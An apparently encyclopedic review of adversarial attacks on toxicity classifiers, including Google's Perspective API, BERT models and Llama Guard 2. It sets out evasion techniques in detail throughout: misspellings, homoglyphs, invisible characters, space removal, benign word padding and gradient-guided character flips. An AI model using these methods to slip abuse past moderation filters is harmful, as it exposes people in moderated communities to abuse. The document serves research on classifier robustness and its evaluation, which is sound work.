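# Adversarial perturbation attacks on toxicity classifiers

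## How a toxicity classifier reads text and how small edits mislead it

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely people are to judge a text abusive. It gives the text a toxicity score, usually from 0 to 1. News sites and social networks use these scores to hold comments back, to warn people while they are typing, or to decide which comments a human moderator sees first. A perturbation is a small change to a text meant to alter the classifier's output while keeping the message clear to readers. A simple example is "You are an idiiot", which people can read easily, but a program that looks up each word in a list will not find "idiiot".

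Research on altering abusive comments to evade toxicity classifiers dates from 2017, when Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, used misspellings and stray punctuation to lower the scores from Perspective, a Google service. Spammers had already been using similar edits against email filters for over a decade. The edits look crude, but they work because of how a classifier processes a comment before scoring it.

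### From text to score to decision

A toxicity classifier learns from human ratings. For Perspective, as Hosseini and colleagues describe, panels of ten people rated comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", where toxic meant a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The trained model estimates how a panel would rate a new comment. It relies only on statistical associations between pieces of text and past ratings, so an attacker can mislead it by altering those pieces.

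A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads, which may be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. The model replaces each token with numbers fixed during training, a single weight in the simplest models and a list of several hundred numbers in a neural network. It then combines the numbers for the whole text into one total, z, and converts that to a score between 0 and 1, usually with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a large positive total gives a score close to 1. Combining the numbers can take several steps. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) attacks one classifier in which a network processes the tokens in order, and the model then takes the maximum, the mean and a weighted average of the results before it computes a score.

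Someone still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a text. Kurita and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best results on their training data. Perspective labeled scores up to 0.40 "unlikely to be considered toxic", according to *All You Need is "Love"* by Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018). A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments. To avoid being flagged, an attacker only has to get a text's score below the threshold.

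### One misspelled insult, four readings

The effect of the misspelling "idiiot" on a classifier depends mostly on the size of the classifier's tokens. In the table, the underscore marks the edge of a word, and the subword split is invented but typical.

| Model's unit | "idiot" | "idiiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Word | one known word | the unknown token |
| Subword | idiot | id + ii + ot |
| Runs of three characters | _id, idi, dio, iot, ot_ | _id, idi, dii, iio, iot, ot_ |
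| Byte | 105 100 105 111 116 | 105 100 105 105 111 116 |

A word model has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every word outside it with the same placeholder, the unknown token, so "idiiot" and a misspelled "lovely" become the same token. That token can itself affect the classification. Gröndahl and colleagues found a model that correctly passed 89 percent of a set of offensive but not hateful tweets, far more than other models did. Its vocabulary was so small that over 40 percent of the words in an average tweet became the unknown token, which the model happened to associate with harmless text.

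Subword tokenizers leave almost no word unknown, because they keep common words whole and build rare ones out of fragments. But the fragments of a misspelled word may have nothing to do with the word. In a harmless example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but with an extra "s" it can split into "ass", which is misleading, and "sembly", which barely appears in the training data. Subword tokenizers are used by most fine-tuned transformers. These are pretrained language models, like BERT and RoBERTa, that developers train further on labeled examples of abuse.

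Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens an edit disturbs across five families of tokenizer. Changing one character disturbed between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, while deleting an entire word disturbed only 1.0 to 1.7. But for the same number of disturbed tokens, a word-level edit moved the model's internal representation about three times as far as a character-level edit. They tested general language models, not toxicity classifiers, but they included BERT's tokenizer.

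Models built on character n-grams, which are short runs of characters, keep more of the evidence, but how much depends on the edit. Counting the space on each side, "idiot" has five three-character runs, and four of them survive the doubled letter. Swapping two letters to get "idoit" leaves only one of the five, the run at the start of the word.

A byte model has no unknown tokens, because there are only 256 possible bytes. The misspelling adds one extra byte, 105, to an otherwise familiar sequence. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that the byte-level model ByT5 was more resilient to such noise for this reason. It also found that noise in general was more harmful in other languages than in English. In Turkish, one misplaced space broke a two-word phrase into nearly meaningless fragments.

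Character-level models can withstand random character changes better than subword models, but they can also lose more accuracy than word models when an attacker searches for an edit that works. With a tenth of the characters replaced at random, a character-level model that Tao and colleagues trained kept 70 percent of its performance on a sentence-similarity task, against 49 to 55 percent for three subword models. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, had a program try every permitted one-character edit to a movie review until the model's classification changed. Accuracy fell from 79 to 59 percent for a word model, from 70 to 33 percent for a character model and from 90 to 46 percent for BERT. Their explanation is that a word model maps most misspellings of a word to the same unknown token, which gives the attacker few distinct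 inputs to try, whereas each misspelling is a new input to a character or subword model, and one of them will probably change the classification. Gröndahl and colleagues, who applied their edits by a preset rule without searching for the best one, found character-based models more robust for hate speech. The models and tasks also differed, but whether the attacker can search probably explains a good part of the disagreement.

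### Changes within words, changes to boundaries, and additions

An attacker can change the characters within a word, change where words begin and end, or add text while leaving the abuse intact. Gröndahl and colleagues sorted their attacks along these lines. The division goes back at least to 2004, when Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* distinguished between tricks that break up words, tricks that disguise them, and tricks that pad a message with extra text.

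Changes within words include ordinary misspellings and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. They also include two kinds of edit that a reader may not notice, which exploit how computers store and display text. Unicode, the standard catalog of the world's characters, gives each character a number called a code point. UTF-8, the most common storage format, writes each code point as one to four bytes, and a font determines its shape on screen. Different characters can therefore look the same, and such pairs are called homoglyphs. For example, the Latin "o" in "idiot" is the single byte 111, while the Cyrillic letter that looks like it is the two bytes 208 190. If the Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin one, a word model has no entry for the word, and even a byte model receives a different sequence.

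In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) replaced one "a" in "paypal" with a Cyrillic "a", and Google Translate rendered the word in Russian as "father". They also used invisible characters, which take up no room on the screen but still sit between the letters in the file. A toxicity classifier rated "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8 percent toxic. The rating fell to 8.2 percent after they inserted stray letters and control characters that make a display erase those letters. The sentence looked the same on the screen.

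A word boundary attack adds or removes spaces so that the classifier divides the text into the wrong units. For a word-level model, one space inside "idiot" turns a known word into two unknown tokens, and removing every space turns the whole comment into one unknown token. Both edits leave most character n-grams unchanged, except those that span an added or removed space.

The last option is benign word insertion, which adds harmless words to abusive text to lower its toxicity score. Every abusive word stays in place, correctly spelled, and the classifier recognizes all of them. A numerical example is the easiest way to see why this works.

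### A worked example

A hypothetical classifier gives each word a weight, averages the weights, subtracts 1 and applies the logistic function. In "you are an idiot", "idiot" has a weight of 12 and the other words have a weight of 0. The average is 12/4 = 3, subtracting 1 gives 2, and the logistic function converts this to a score of 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the comment.

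If a commenter misspells "idiot", the word becomes the unknown token, which has weight 0 in this model, so the average is 0, the total is −1 and the score is 0.27. If the commenter instead keeps the insult and adds eight pleasant words with a weight of −1 each, the weights come to 12 − 8 = 4 over twelve words, an average of 0.33, and the score is 0.34. Both edits get the comment through. The misspelling removes the signal, leaving the score of a comment with no evidence either way, while the added words dilute the signal because the model now divides the insult's weight of 12 among twelve words instead of four.

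Some classifiers add the weights up instead of averaging them, and for those the picture changes.

| Text | Score if averaged | Score if summed |
|---|---|---|
| Original insult | 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| "idiot" misspelled | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Eight words of weight −1 added | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Eight words of weight 0 added | 0.50 | above 0.99 |

Misspelling works equally well whether the classifier sums word weights or averages them, but padding works better against an average. In a sum, neutral words have no effect, and it takes eleven words with negative weights to offset the insult enough to bring the score down to 0.50. In an average, even neutral words lower the score. This can happen without an attacker, since one "idiot" in an otherwise neutral twenty-word complaint scores only 0.40.

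The same contrast appears in real classifiers, though they are more complicated. Kurita and colleagues tested the two kinds of edit separately on BERT, using Wikipedia comments. Disguising the toxic words lowered the share of toxic comments it caught from 91 to 61 percent. Adding harmless text copied from elsewhere in the same comment lowered it only to 88 percent. They likewise explain the gap by saying that disguising words removes the toxic signal, while padding only dilutes it. The comparison is a little uneven, because misspelling and padding can't be measured on a common scale, and an attacker could have added more padding.

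### Good words and spam filters

Email spammers used a tactic similar to padding earlier, and it has been well studied. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examined what happens when a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek trained two common types of filter on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both types belong in the "summed" column above, because they give each word a positive or negative weight and compare the sum with a threshold. By 2005 spammers were also disguising words with spellings like "vi@gra".

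The choice of words mattered a great deal. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, presumably because so much spam already contained random words. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the right source of ordinary English, adding 112 of these words got half the blocked spam past one filter, and adding 149 got half past the other. Success also depended on the filter. When Wittel and Wu added a hundred common English words to a short spam message, one filter accepted 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate, while a second caught every version they tried.

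An attacker relying on educated guesswork needs those 112 and 149 words. Lowd and Meek then let the attacker send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. With a few thousand tests, 59 words were enough for the first filter and 20 for the second. With 60,000 to 70,000 tests, the numbers fell to 29 and 9.

### What the attacker can see

Results from different studies are hard to compare without knowing what access the attacker had. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be exact scores that show whether each edit is helping, or just a yes or no. In a white-box attack, the attacker also uses the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change to which token would move the score fastest, without trial and error.

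An attacker with no access to the target can transfer an attack, which means working out the edits on another model and hoping they carry over. Kurita and colleagues needed only a simple word-weight model, which they trained on public comments with toxicity labels. They took the 50,000 words it linked most strongly to toxicity and disguised them wherever they appeared. They never consulted the classifiers they were attacking, because ordinary users would have no way to do so. A white-box result is closer to a worst case. It is good evidence that a weakness exists but poor evidence that anyone on a comment page will find it.

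Attacks designed for one classifier can fail badly against another. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, made white-box attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and then tested the altered texts on Llama Guard 2, a much larger safety classifier from Meta. At most 15 percent of the successful attacks transferred, though a direct attack on Llama Guard 2 succeeded 80.5 percent of the time on one of the two datasets. The low transfer rate needs careful interpretation because an attack counts as transferred only if the second model classified the original text correctly. On the other dataset, a collection of online comments, Llama Guard 2 recognized only about 6.5 percent of the toxic comments, so attacks on most of them could not count.

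### How researchers count success

Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches. It suits attack studies because the people with a reason to evade the filter are those who post abuse. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. It doesn't count the toxic texts a classifier misses, so it is a poor measure of evasion. Suppose a classifier flags 100 comments, 90 of them toxic, and an attack then hides half of those 90. Recall halves, but precision falls only from 90 to 82 percent.

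F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are. A change in F1 does not show which of the two moved. The score also depends on which texts are included. On a set of tweets, Kurita and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.84 averaged over toxic and harmless texts, while their best figure for the toxic class alone was 0.73. When comparing individual attacks, Gröndahl and colleagues report F1 for the hateful class alone, because those were the texts they altered.

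AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it barely changes if an attack pushes most toxic texts just below the threshold but leaves them above most harmless ones. This happened to BERT in the tests by Kurita and colleagues, where the combined attack lowered AUC from 0.974 to 0.901, which looks tolerable, but lowered recall from 0.914 to 0.604.

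Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose label an attack flips. It doesn't measure how many queries the attack took, how mangled the texts were, or which way the labels changed, though the direction can change what a result means. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that their attack cut the accuracy of every BERT and RoBERTa classifier to nearly zero, but they calculated that accuracy only on texts where the attack had worked. On the online comments, it worked for 67.9 percent of texts against BERT and 32.6 percent against RoBERTa. If the failed attacks were included, BERT would still have labeled roughly a quarter of the comments correctly, and RoBERTa around 60 percent.

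Most of the flips also made the classifier label a harmless comment as toxic, which is a real fault but doesn't let abuse through. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, and the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 4,443 of the successes, or 88 percent, were of this kind. One example is a complaint that the immigration system in the USA is full of absurdities, which the classifier marked as toxic after "USA" was changed to "us".

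All of these measures depend on the altered text still being toxic, and researchers normally carry the original label over to it. Hosseini and colleagues define an adversarial text as one that contains "the same highly abusive language" as the original. That is hard to dispute for homoglyphs and invisible characters, because the reader sees the same sentence. It is less certain for misspellings, since a word scrambled past recognition no longer works as an insult. For added words, Gröndahl and colleagues argue that hateful material makes an ordinary comment hateful, but harmless material may not make a hateful comment ordinary. Enough friendly words can, however, turn an insult into teasing. Some researchers, including Kurita and colleagues and Pruthi and colleagues, have had people read samples of the altered texts to check whether the original label still applies. Without such a check,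 a study can count a low toxicity score as an error when the classifier was right.

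## Tests of Google's Perspective API since 2017

Perspective is a free online service that scores how toxic a text is. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and will close it on December 31, 2026. A website sends it a comment through an API, a connection that lets one program query another, and gets a score back in about a tenth of a second. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. They also counted 241 research papers that used or studied it.

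Outsiders never had the model itself, so they could only run black-box attacks or transfer attacks from other models.

### Nine phrases from the demonstration page

Jigsaw opened a demonstration page on February 23, 2017, where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score, according to a University of Washington report at the time. Hosseini and colleagues at the university tested it the next day. They took nine insulting phrases from the page's samples on climate change, Brexit and the US election, and edited the insulting words by hand. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters or put a dot inside a word, and in one phrase they put spaces between all the letters of a word. The page displayed scores as percentages, so 84 percent is a toxicity score of 0.84.

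The original phrases scored between 0.79 and 0.91, and the edited ones between 0.02 and 0.20. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered the score of a comment about climate change that ended "If you think differently you're an idiot" from 0.84 to 0.20. Adding a single dot inside "stupid" caused the largest drop, from 0.86 to 0.02.

These figures don't measure how often a misspelling gets past the classifier. Hosseini and colleagues describe an attacker who keeps trying edits until the score drops, and they don't say how many of their own attempts failed. Some probably did, because they found Perspective "somewhat robust" when they changed toxic words at random. They also noticed that most misspelled or random words scored 0.34, as one would expect if Perspective treated them all as the same unknown token.

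An edit that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on the same word in another, so an attacker could build up a dictionary of misspellings that work and stop experimenting. The paper gives no success rate for this reuse.

Hosseini and colleagues also found the opposite error with the same nine phrases. When they negated the insults, the scores stayed between 0.65 and 0.84. "If they voted for Hilary they are not idiots" scored 0.81, against 0.90 for the original. On average, negating a phrase lowered its score by 0.09, while misspelling it lowered the score by 0.72. Some of the negated phrases are still impolite, but the difference between these drops strongly suggests that the score depended mostly on whether a known insult appeared, and only a little on what the sentence said about anyone.

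Hosseini and colleagues proposed three defenses but tested none of them. Jigsaw could train the model on misspelled insults labeled as toxic, though they thought it impractical to cover every variant of every word. It could run a spell checker first, at the risk of more false alarms. Or a site could temporarily block users after several rejected comments, since an attacker needs trial and error. Their finding that misspellings can be reused weakens the last idea, because someone who brings a list of working misspellings, or tests them on the public demonstration page, leaves no rejected comments for the site to count.

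Hosseini et al. (2017) also worried about user feedback. Perspective's website invited users to say when a score was wrong, which suggested that Jigsaw might train on the answers. If so, people could submit false corrections until the model learned to treat certain abuse as harmless. Hosseini et al. did not test this.

### Automated attacks in 2018 and 2019

Nine hand-edited phrases can prove that a weakness exists, but estimating how often an attack works takes a program and a larger sample. Brown, Jain and colleagues, a group at the New York Institute of Technology that included undergraduate researchers, made an early attempt in *Adversarial Text Generation for Google's Perspective*, a 2018 conference paper with Jain as first author.

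Researchers sent Perspective unlabeled comments and used its answers to train a surrogate, a stand-in model whose parameters they could inspect. They then ran a white-box attack on the surrogate, which changed the numbers that represent each word. Because the resulting numbers rarely matched a real word, the program looked for real words nearby, kept the candidates closest in meaning, and sent the rewritten comment to Perspective. With 10,000 queries and three changed words per comment, the attack succeeded 25 percent of the time. Changing more words raised the success rate, but using more queries did not. The attack consistently failed on long comments because they contained too many toxic words.

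The 25 percent figure probably overstates Perspective's weakness, because replacing whole words can remove the abuse. In one example, "some of the most ignorant racist people" became "some of the most not racist people", and the score fell from 0.76 to 0.46. Brown and colleagues call the new meaning "murky". A reader could reasonably conclude that the accusation is gone, in which case Perspective was right to lower the score.

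The group's 2019 paper, *Acoustic and Visual Approaches to Adversarial Text Generation for Google Perspective*, turned to respelling words by sound or appearance. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, reprint one of its examples, a comment that calls supporters of the British politician Jeremy Corbyn "deluded" and "stupid". Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.27, even though the only disguised word is Corbyn's name. The altered version also lacks two of the original's periods, so the unfamiliar characters, the missing sentence breaks or both could have caused the drop.

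### How one network learned to imitate an attack

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) wanted a fast attack that needed no guidance from Perspective. They started from a white-box attack on character-level models that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *HotFlip*.

*HotFlip* looks for the single character whose replacement would do the most damage. The model's loss, L, is a number that grows as its prediction moves away from the correct label, so the attacker wants L to rise. For the computer, every position in the text has one slot per possible character, with a 1 in the slot of the character that is there and a 0 in all the others. Calculus gives the rate at which L would change if the number in any slot went up slightly. Replacing character a with character b at position i switches slot b on and slot a off, so the estimated increase in L is

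(rate for slot b at position i) − (rate for slot a at position i).

The attack picks the replacement with the highest estimate. A comment of 50 characters, with 96 characters to choose from, allows 50 × 95 = 4,750 single replacements, and one calculation ranks them all. The ranking is approximate because the rates describe tiny changes, while a replacement is a full jump from 0 to 1. If one replacement isn't enough, the program repeats the process while keeping several promising versions of the text, which is slow.

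Gil and colleagues used this attack as a teacher:

1. They trained their own toxicity classifier, the source model, on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Google's parent company had published with labels.
2. They ran *HotFlip* against the source model on 13,815 toxic comments until it rated each one less than 15 percent likely to be toxic. They recorded every step: the text so far, the position changed and the new character.
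3. They trained a second network on tens of thousands of these steps. Given a text, it learned to predict which position the attack would change next, and to what.
4. They had the second network alter 136 other toxic comments until the source model no longer classified them as toxic, and only then sent the results to Perspective.

The second network produced attacks 19 to 39 times faster than versions of *HotFlip* of similar quality. Its attacks on the source model took about five character changes per comment, compared with 56 when the changes were random. They took fewer than two for the 85 percent of comments without repeated profanity. Hosseini and colleagues had similarly found that random changes to toxic words affected Perspective much less than chosen ones.

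On Perspective, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42 percent of the comments lost their toxic label. Gil and colleagues counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and everything between as uncertain. The 42 percent includes an unreported number of comments that only became uncertain, some of which a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still have flagged. With a sample of only 136 altered comments, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 34 to 50 percent. All 136 had fooled the source model, so more than half of the attacks did not fully transfer to Perspective.

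People still recognized the abuse in the altered sentences. Five annotators judged 87.6 percent of altered toxic sentences to be toxic, compared with 89.8 percent of unaltered ones. Gil and colleagues produced these altered sentences with a different version of their network that changed more characters per comment, which if anything made the abuse harder to recognize.

### The 2017 phrases in later years

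Several researchers have retested Perspective on the nine phrases from the demonstration page. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues entered the phrases with the same edits, and this time the scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.94. They then removed all the spaces from each phrase and added the word "love" at the end, a new attack that they also ran on seven research models. All nine phrases then scored 0.37 or lower on Perspective, below its 0.40 limit for text unlikely to be toxic.

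Wunderlin (2022) repeated the "love" attack on the same phrases four years later in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Zurich, *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*. The table gives the score of each altered phrase.

| Phrase | 2017 edit | Score in 2017 | Same edit, 2018 | "Love", 2018 | "Love", 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ...you're an idiot | doubled letter | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
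| They're stupid, it's getting warmer... | dot | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| They are liberal idiots... | dots | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| idiots. backward thinking people... | doubled letters, dot | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| They are stupid and ignorant... | dots | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| It's stupid and wrong | swapped letters | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| If they voted for Hilary... | dot | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
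| Anyone who voted for Trump... | dot | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Screw you trump supporters | spaces | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| **Average, altered** | | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| **Average, unaltered, same year** | | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

By 2018, Perspective's scores had recovered much more for some edits than for others. The phrases altered only by a doubled or swapped letter scored at most 0.06 below their unaltered versions. The five phrases altered only with dots scored 0.19 to 0.54 below theirs, and one still scored under 0.40. With so few phrases, the difference could be due to their wording, but it suggests that Perspective became robust to misspelled insults sooner than to punctuated ones.

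Eight of the nine "love" scores from 2018 are either 0.35 or 0.37, although the phrases differ in length, topic and insult. That would make sense if the model treated the joined-up words as a single unknown token and recognized only "love".

Wunderlin found a clearer version of the same pattern in a larger test on 2,550 German posts and comments, using Perspective's separate score for attacks on a person's identity. With the spaces removed, over 1,500 texts received the identical score of 0.702169. Adding "Liebe", the German for "love", changed the score of all these texts to 0.070573. Perspective evidently gave the joined-up text a fixed default score, which changed to another fixed score when one legible friendly word was added.

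In 2022, Ye and colleagues rescored two of the comments edited in 2017, and got 0.88 for the one with "idiiot" and 0.86 for the one with "mo.ron". Wunderlin scored the unaltered comments at 0.85 and 0.90 the same year, so by then the edits had practically no effect. Kahu and Ahuja also retried the 2017 edits and called them "futile" in *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025), but gave no scores. The paper describes a class project and its latest references are from 2019, so the tests probably date from then and are weak evidence of how Perspective behaves today.

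Whether the "love" attack still worked in 2022 depends on the threshold. Only one of the nine altered phrases scored below 0.40, and Wunderlin concluded that Perspective had become significantly more robust. But by 2022 the demonstration page classed only scores above 0.7 as toxic. All nine altered phrases scored below 0.7, and the unaltered versions of eight of them scored above it.

### General robustness or repair of known cases

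Jigsaw may have made Perspective better at reading disguised words in general, or retraining may have taught it the particular misspellings that researchers had made public. The nine phrases can't show which explanation is right, because they are not independent test material. They came from Jigsaw's own page, and the edits had been in print since February 2017. Perspective also stored submitted comments by default, as Wunderlin notes, so the researchers' tests could have ended up in its training data, though none of these studies shows that they did.

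Kahu and Ahuja provide the best evidence that the repair was narrow. They found that the 2017 edits no longer worked, but that new edits made by simple rules still lowered Perspective's scores. They used 20,705 tweets from a hate speech dataset. They identified the most toxic words in each tweet by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the score fell. They then altered those words, or the spaces throughout the tweet, and counted how many tweets fell below 0.66, their threshold for toxicity.

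Swapping letters in the middle of the most toxic words, an edit similar to those from 2017, moved 31.2 percent of the tweets out of that range. Removing all the spaces moved 79.8 percent. Misspellings therefore still worked at least some of the time, even if the specific ones from 2017 no longer did.

The paper's headline result, 86.8 percent for a combination of two edits, is less impressive than it looks. About seven points come from tweets that Perspective did not score, returning a message that it needed more training data for the language. A website could hold such unscored comments for a moderator instead of publishing them. A tweet whose score fell only from 0.67 to 0.65 also counted as a success. Kahu and Ahuja's evidence that the tweets remained hateful was the unanimous agreement of classmates who saw examples during a presentation.

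There is also some evidence of broader improvement. The "love" attack lowered the scores of the nine English phrases by an average of 0.61 in 2018 and 0.28 in 2022. The attack had been published by 2022, so Jigsaw could have trained Perspective against it. But Wunderlin also tested German translations of the phrases, which were not in the earlier papers, and the attack lowered their scores by an average of 0.37. If Perspective had only memorized the English examples, the gap between the two languages would probably have been bigger. The German results were erratic, however, with one phrase falling from 0.87 to 0.03 and another going from 0.93 to 0.94. Perspective also used a separate model for German, and there was no earlier German measurement to compare with.

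The improvement up to 2022 probably did not come from a new design. According to Wunderlin, languages that Perspective had long supported still ran on the older system then, not on the byte-level model that Jigsaw was introducing.

The automated attacks from 2019 varied more than the hand-made ones in how well they kept working. Gil and colleagues had lowered one comment's score from 0.79 to 0.07 by changing a single letter in a swear word. When Ye and colleagues rescored the altered comment in 2022, it scored 0.55. The score for the comment about Corbyn's supporters rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Ye and colleagues infer that Perspective had developed defenses against machine-generated attacks, but four sentences, two of which people had edited by hand, are weak evidence for this. In the same paper, they found that altered spellings written by real users still made Perspective miss more toxic comments.

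On balance, Perspective seems to have become much better at simple misspellings of common insults, and somewhat better at text without spaces. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of applying old edits and newly invented ones of the same kind to the same insults, then scoring them all on the same day. If the new edits had fooled Perspective as rarely as the old ones, that would have shown the improvement was general.

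### Small samples, a changing model and the closure

Most of these results are based on very little text. The studies that followed Perspective over time used nine phrases or fewer, which the original researchers had picked to demonstrate an attack. Such phrases can't be used to estimate how often abuse gets through on a real site, where comments are longer, insults are less standard, and the site chooses its own threshold. The 20,705 tweets are a much larger sample, but they come from one platform in 2014 and 2015.

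Results from different years are also hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce all of them there. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues examined how retraining affected the scores of unaltered text by rescoring a well-known collection of text openings used to test language models. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, about 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net drop of 49 percent in the number labeled toxic.

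A changed score for an altered comment can therefore mean that the model now recognizes the disguised text, or that it now scores all comments differently. The second effect can be large, as the average score for the nine unaltered phrases rose from 0.85 in 2017 to 0.94 in 2018, then fell to 0.81 in 2022. Gröndahl and colleagues and Wunderlin rescored the originals along with the altered versions, so their comparisons are valid. Ye and colleagues list only the altered sentences for 2022, so it is impossible to tell how much the attack still affects the 0.55 score for the comment from Gil and colleagues.

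Researchers will not be able to repeat these tests after December 31, 2026, when the service closes under the schedule in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. As of early December 2026, those who already have access have less than four weeks left. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for new access after February. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

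Hartmann and colleagues preserved and published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, with identifiers in place of the texts. Later researchers can look up how Perspective scored a comment in one of those datasets, but the archive is of limited use for studying attacks because each new edit creates a text that has no score in it. Repeating an attack would require the model itself, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the versions for each language.

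## Removing spaces and adding harmless words

Outsiders could attack Perspective but could not retrain it to test a defense. Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven research classifiers from four published papers, attacked each one, retrained it on altered text and attacked it again.

### The seven classifiers

Two of the classifiers take sequences of one to five characters as input. One is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each sequence, and the other is a small neural network. Both were trained on Wikipedia comments, 13,590 of them personal attacks and 102,274 ordinary.

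The other five models take words as input and were trained on tweets. One is a logistic regression from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), which sorts tweets into hate speech, offensive but not hateful language, and neither. The other four are neural networks that only separate hateful tweets from the rest. One is an LSTM, which reads the words in order and keeps a running memory of them. The other three are versions of a CNN+GRU, which first picks out short patterns of words and then reads those patterns in order. Gröndahl and colleagues trained each version on a different set of tweets: the Davidson tweets with the two non-hateful classes merged, a set of racist and sexist tweets that was also used to train the LSTM, and a small set about refugees and Muslims.

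When the four two-class designs were trained on the same data, their F1 scores, averaged over both classes, differed by at most 0.07 on unaltered text. The differences were much larger under attack.

### How the attacks worked

Gröndahl and colleagues ran six attacks on the hateful texts in each test set, all by preset rules.

The typo attack swapped two letters inside a word and left the first and last letters alone, because psychologists had found that changes in the middle of a word disturb readers least. It picked the letters at random but favored those near the middle and near each other. Pajola (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, a master's thesis by one of the team, uses "swords" as an example. The program first picks "o" or "r" with a probability of 43 percent each, or "w" or "d" with 7 percent each. If it picks "r", it swaps it with "o" 84 percent of the time, which gives "swrods".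 The leetspeak attack was not random and replaced every occurrence of five letters with similar-looking digits.

One spacing attack split each content word in two at a random point, and the other removed every space.

The last two attacks left the abusive text unchanged and added 10 to 50 random words at the end. One took them from the 1,000 most common words in a large collection of English books, leaving out function words such as "the". The other used common words from the non-hateful part of the classifier's own training data, which an attacker would have to know or guess. The additions were long relative to the tweets, which averaged 20 words. Adding 30 words, the middle of the range, to a tweet of that length makes 60 percent of the result padding.

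The table gives F1 for the hateful class. The number before each arrow is the score under attack, and the number after it is the score under the same attack after the classifier was trained on altered texts.

| Classifier and data | Unaltered | Spaces removed | Spaces added | Common words added | Non-hateful words added | Leetspeak | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.71 |
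| Neural network, characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.55 → 0.71 |
| CNN+GRU, words, merged Davidson tweets | 0.43 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.38 | 0.01 → 0.27 | 0.00 → 0.33 | 0.31 → 0.35 |
| CNN+GRU, words, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.27 → 0.67 |
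| CNN+GRU, words, refugee tweets | 0.69 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.08 → 0.63 | 0.18 → 0.70 | 0.14 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.76 | 0.23 → 0.61 |
| LSTM, words, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.68 | 0.15 → 0.69 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.66 |
| Logistic regression, words, three-class Davidson tweets | 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.18 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.44 | 0.45 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.48 | 0.30 → 0.42 |

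### What removing spaces and adding words did

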